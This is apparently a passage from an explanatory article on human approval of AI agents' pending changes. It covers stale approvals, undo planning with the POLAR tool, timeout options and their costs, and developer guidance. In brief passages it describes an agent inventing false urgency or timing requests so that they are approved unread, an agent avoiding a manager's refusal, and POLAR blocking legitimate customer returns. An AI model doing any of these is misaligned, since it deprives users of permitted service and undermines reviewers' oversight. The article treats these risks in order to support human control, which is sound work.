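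Deadlines can also do harm. A manager with ten urgent requests may approve them all without reading them, and an agent could invent a deadline to get approval. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives false urgency as an example of the manipulation that Claude should never use against a user's interests.

Reviewers also answer faster when they get fewer requests. AWS describes standing approvals, which let a reviewer approve a routine operation once so that later operations of the same kind can go ahead without a new request. It advises limiting each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. Standing approvals remove the wait for these later operations, but the reviewer has to judge them before seeing them.

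### Checking again before acting on a late yes

A late approval can cause a new mistake. Suppose the agent asks on Monday whether to email 400 customers about their new discount codes, and the manager agrees nine days later. By then, a colleague has moved 30 of them to a different discount. If the agent sends all the emails anyway, those 30 customers will get the wrong offer, and nobody can recall the emails.

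Cloudflare's approval system can have this problem because it reuses the logged results of earlier calls. A program that looked up the customer list before asking for approval continues with the nine-day-old list unless the developer adds a new lookup after the approval.

The agent should note the version of every record its plan relies on and compare those versions with the live ones when approval arrives. If nothing has changed, the agent goes ahead. If a record has changed, the agent revises the part of the plan that relies on it and asks for approval again. A database can compare the versions and write the changes in one transaction, so that nobody can alter a record in between, but this is rarely possible with an outside service.

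On a busy system, the agent could have to keep asking for approval indefinitely. If relevant changes arrive at random, once every ten days on average, about half of all plans are out of date after a week, and each new request starts another wait. The manager can avoid this by approving limits, such as "up to 450 customers and no discount above 20%", instead of an exact list. The agent then has to ask again only if the plan no longer fits the limits.

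Ding and colleagues describe a recent benchmark, Momento, that tests a related skill. Its tasks run over several sessions while the goals change, so an agent has to check whether what it learned earlier still holds before it acts.

### Planning the undo before the action

The fixed cost of an undo is lower if someone has worked out the steps in advance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, present a program that does this before each action. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other tool can reverse it and how completely. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks these rules against the current data and searches for a recovery sequence, the list of steps that would reverse the call. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The plans that passed in the study's tests had the scores in the first four rows below:

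| How far the step can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 1.00 |
| Inverse that works only under a condition, which holds | 0.99 |
| Compensation with a small loss | 0.855 |
| Compensation with a larger loss | 0.81 |
| No undo, or an effect outside the system | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its worst step. A plan that changes a record and makes a booking with a small cancellation fee would score 0.855, above the threshold of 0.80. If the plan also sends an email, the score drops to zero and POLAR blocks the call. A reviewer could read the recovery sequence before approving anything and see which step can't be undone.

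Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two that did best without POLAR lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, one of them by 0.24 points, possibly because it blocked returns and exchanges that customers had legitimately asked for.

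The gains may have little to do with recovery sequences. In a separate test with one small model on the airline tasks, a version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087 points, while the full version gained 0.080. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a crude blocker might do as well. They never ran the recovery sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The version of POLAR closest to an approval gate asks the user to confirm a doubtful call instead of blocking it, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

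POLAR scores an action when the agent proposes it, but an action that is reversible then may not be a week later. Since the program rebuilds its representation of the current data at every turn, a developer could rerun the search each day and warn the reviewer when a recovery step is about to become unavailable. Kang and colleagues did not test this use.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires any permission to make an external change to include instructions for compensating for it. Actions that nobody can compensate for need explicit authorization. The system also saves a checkpoint before an action takes effect. One component decides what an agent may do, and four others enforce the decision on the network, in identity systems, on devices and in data stores. Besides allowing or denying an action, the first component can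 pause it, escalate it to a higher authority such as a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll back earlier steps.

A deferred action waits for a condition until a deadline. Tallam mentions, as a one-line example, that "Defer may time out into Rollback", which would remove a pending change if no answer came. Under the paper's definition of deferral, though, a missed deadline more often leads to a pause or an escalation. Escalation asks a person, and its definition sets no deadline, so the agent waits until the person replies. To get a timed rollback, a developer would have to defer the action and make approval the condition.

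Permissions in this design also expire, which stops an agent from acting on authority it no longer has. But the agent or its operator may need permission to undo the change after a late refusal, so this permission has to outlast the wait.

Tallam built and tested the component that makes the decisions, but leaves testing the whole system with working agents to later research. According to Tallam, existing software falls furthest short of the design in rollback. When several agents have changed the same data, for example, Tallam adopts a standard method of detecting conflicts but doesn't work out the details.

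Few other systems do even this much. Of the 435 works on persistent agents that Ding and colleagues classified, only 27 (about 6%) include any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. Some of the 27 restore only the agent's own memory, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some undo an external effect, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the last group is much smaller than 27. They call their figures estimates rather than a full count of the field, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed much of it.

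### What to do when nobody answers

Even with a deadline in the request, some reviewers won't reply in time. The company then has four options, and each treats the pending change differently:

| At the timeout | Effect on the pending change | If the answer would have been no | If the answer would have been yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Stays in place | Undo cost keeps rising | The next step is late |
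| Ask another approver | Stays in place for now | Undo cost rises until the second person answers | The next step is slightly late |
| Revert | Disappears | The company pays that day's undo cost | The company pays to undo the change and then redo it |
| Approve automatically | Stays for good | The company suffers the harm, and the next step runs too | No cost |

For an agent's own actions, AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer or management, or falling back to a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". Blocking is safe for the step awaiting approval, but it leaves the steps the agent has already taken in place. For a pending change, it therefore has the same effect as waiting, except that the request now looks closed and people are unlikely to return to it.

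AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval at a timeout for low-risk changes and sends riskier ones to a backup approver. This advice covers changes that people make to an agent, such as rewording its instructions or giving it a new tool, which must first pass automated tests and can be reversed automatically if quality drops. A new price in a live shop usually has neither safeguard, so a company shouldn't apply the same rule there without further checks.

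Automatic approval also gives an agent, or the employee who runs it, a reason to send requests when reviewers are unlikely to be working. A request sent on Friday evening with a 24-hour timeout will probably be approved without anyone reading it.

A second approver is often the best option if one is available before the next undo deadline. In the example, the company could pay up to €440 to get an answer on day 2 instead of day 3 without being worse off. Fixed timers may go off too late. Cloudflare's sample code escalates after 24 hours, which would leave a day before the supplier's deadline, but it times out after seven days, just as the backup expires. It would be better to set timers by counting back from the earliest deadline and allowing for the time the second approver needs.

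The timer should run outside the agent. AWS says one of its services for agents ends a session that fails to respond to health checks for 15 minutes, which can happen when the agent's program stops to wait for a reviewer. A reversal that exists only as a plan in that session would then never run.

### Reverting before a deadline

Automatic reversion sounds like the cautious choice, since it removes the change before the undo cost jumps. Whether it saves money depends on how likely the manager is to refuse. Suppose her answer is due on day 3 and covers the codes and the order together. Undoing them costs €600 on day 2 and €2,800 on day 3. Let p be the chance that she refuses, and R the cost of making the changes again if she approves. The average costs are:

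- **Waiting until day 3:** €2,800 × p
- **Reverting on day 2:** €600 + (1 − p) × R

At a 20% chance of refusal, waiting costs €560 on average. Reverting costs at least €600 even if redoing the work is free, so waiting is cheaper whatever R is. At 50%, waiting costs €1,400, and reverting is cheaper if R is below €1,600. Reverting can be cheaper only if the chance of refusal is above 21.4%.

| Chance of refusal | Revert on day 2 if redoing the changes costs less than |
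|---|---|
| 20% | Never |
| 25% | €133 |
| 30% | €343 |
| 40% | €867 |
| 50% | €1,600 |

A company that approves four out of five of its agent's changes should therefore not revert these automatically, even if it expects the manager to miss the deadline by more than a day. A mistake can't cost more than the €3,000 of harm it does when left in place, so waiting costs at most €600 on average. Reverting can be cheaper when mistakes do more harm. If L were €10,000 and the answer came on day 7, a refusal would cost €6,600, and with a 20% chance of refusal, reverting on day 2 would be cheaper than waiting for any R below €900.

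The company can often revert just the part with the deadline. Cancelling the order on day 2 is free, and the codes can stay. If the agent does nothing and the manager refuses everything on day 3, the cheapest response is to restore the codes for €800 and accept €500 of harm from the order. At a 20% chance of refusal, that averages €260. If the order has already been cancelled, a refusal costs only the €800, or €160 on average. The company has to place the order again only if the manager approves it, which has an 80% chance, so cancelling saves money on average if reordering costs less than €125. That is likely if the supplier still has the goods.

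An agent sometimes can't redo a change after reverting it. For example, npm bars the reuse of a removed version number, and a hotel may have sold the cancelled room to someone else. The agent should check whether it can redo a change before reverting it.

The reversal can also go wrong, so it needs to use one of the methods that remove only the agent's edits. If the manager approves at 2:59 p.m. and the timer runs out at 3:00, the system must act on her approval because it came first and ignore the timer, or it will undo the changes she has just approved. AWS recommends testing rollback procedures every quarter, because companies that don't tend to discover a broken one when they urgently need it.

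### What developers tell their models

Timers and locks cover only the situations people planned for. In other situations, the outcome depends on how the model behaves, and the companies that train models publish guidance on that behavior.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not undermine people who legitimately act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action, even if it is confident that it is right. When undoing an action would do more harm than it removes, a well-meaning agent can have a reason to avoid the manager's decision. Under Anthropic's guidance it shouldn't, but it can tell her what harm a refusal would do.

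Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to ask for confirmation more often than necessary on simple tasks. But Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. Most pending changes fall between these two cases, so Claude has to use its judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version, since updated, lists controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). In a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI writes that an agent should fill in missing details on its own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent that follows this advice would choose the refundable room without asking and mention the cancellation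 date when it reports back.

It is hard to tell how well models follow such guidance while they wait for an answer. OpenAI has published tests of how closely its models follow the Model Spec, but so far these cover only text conversations, where the model has no pending changes to undo.
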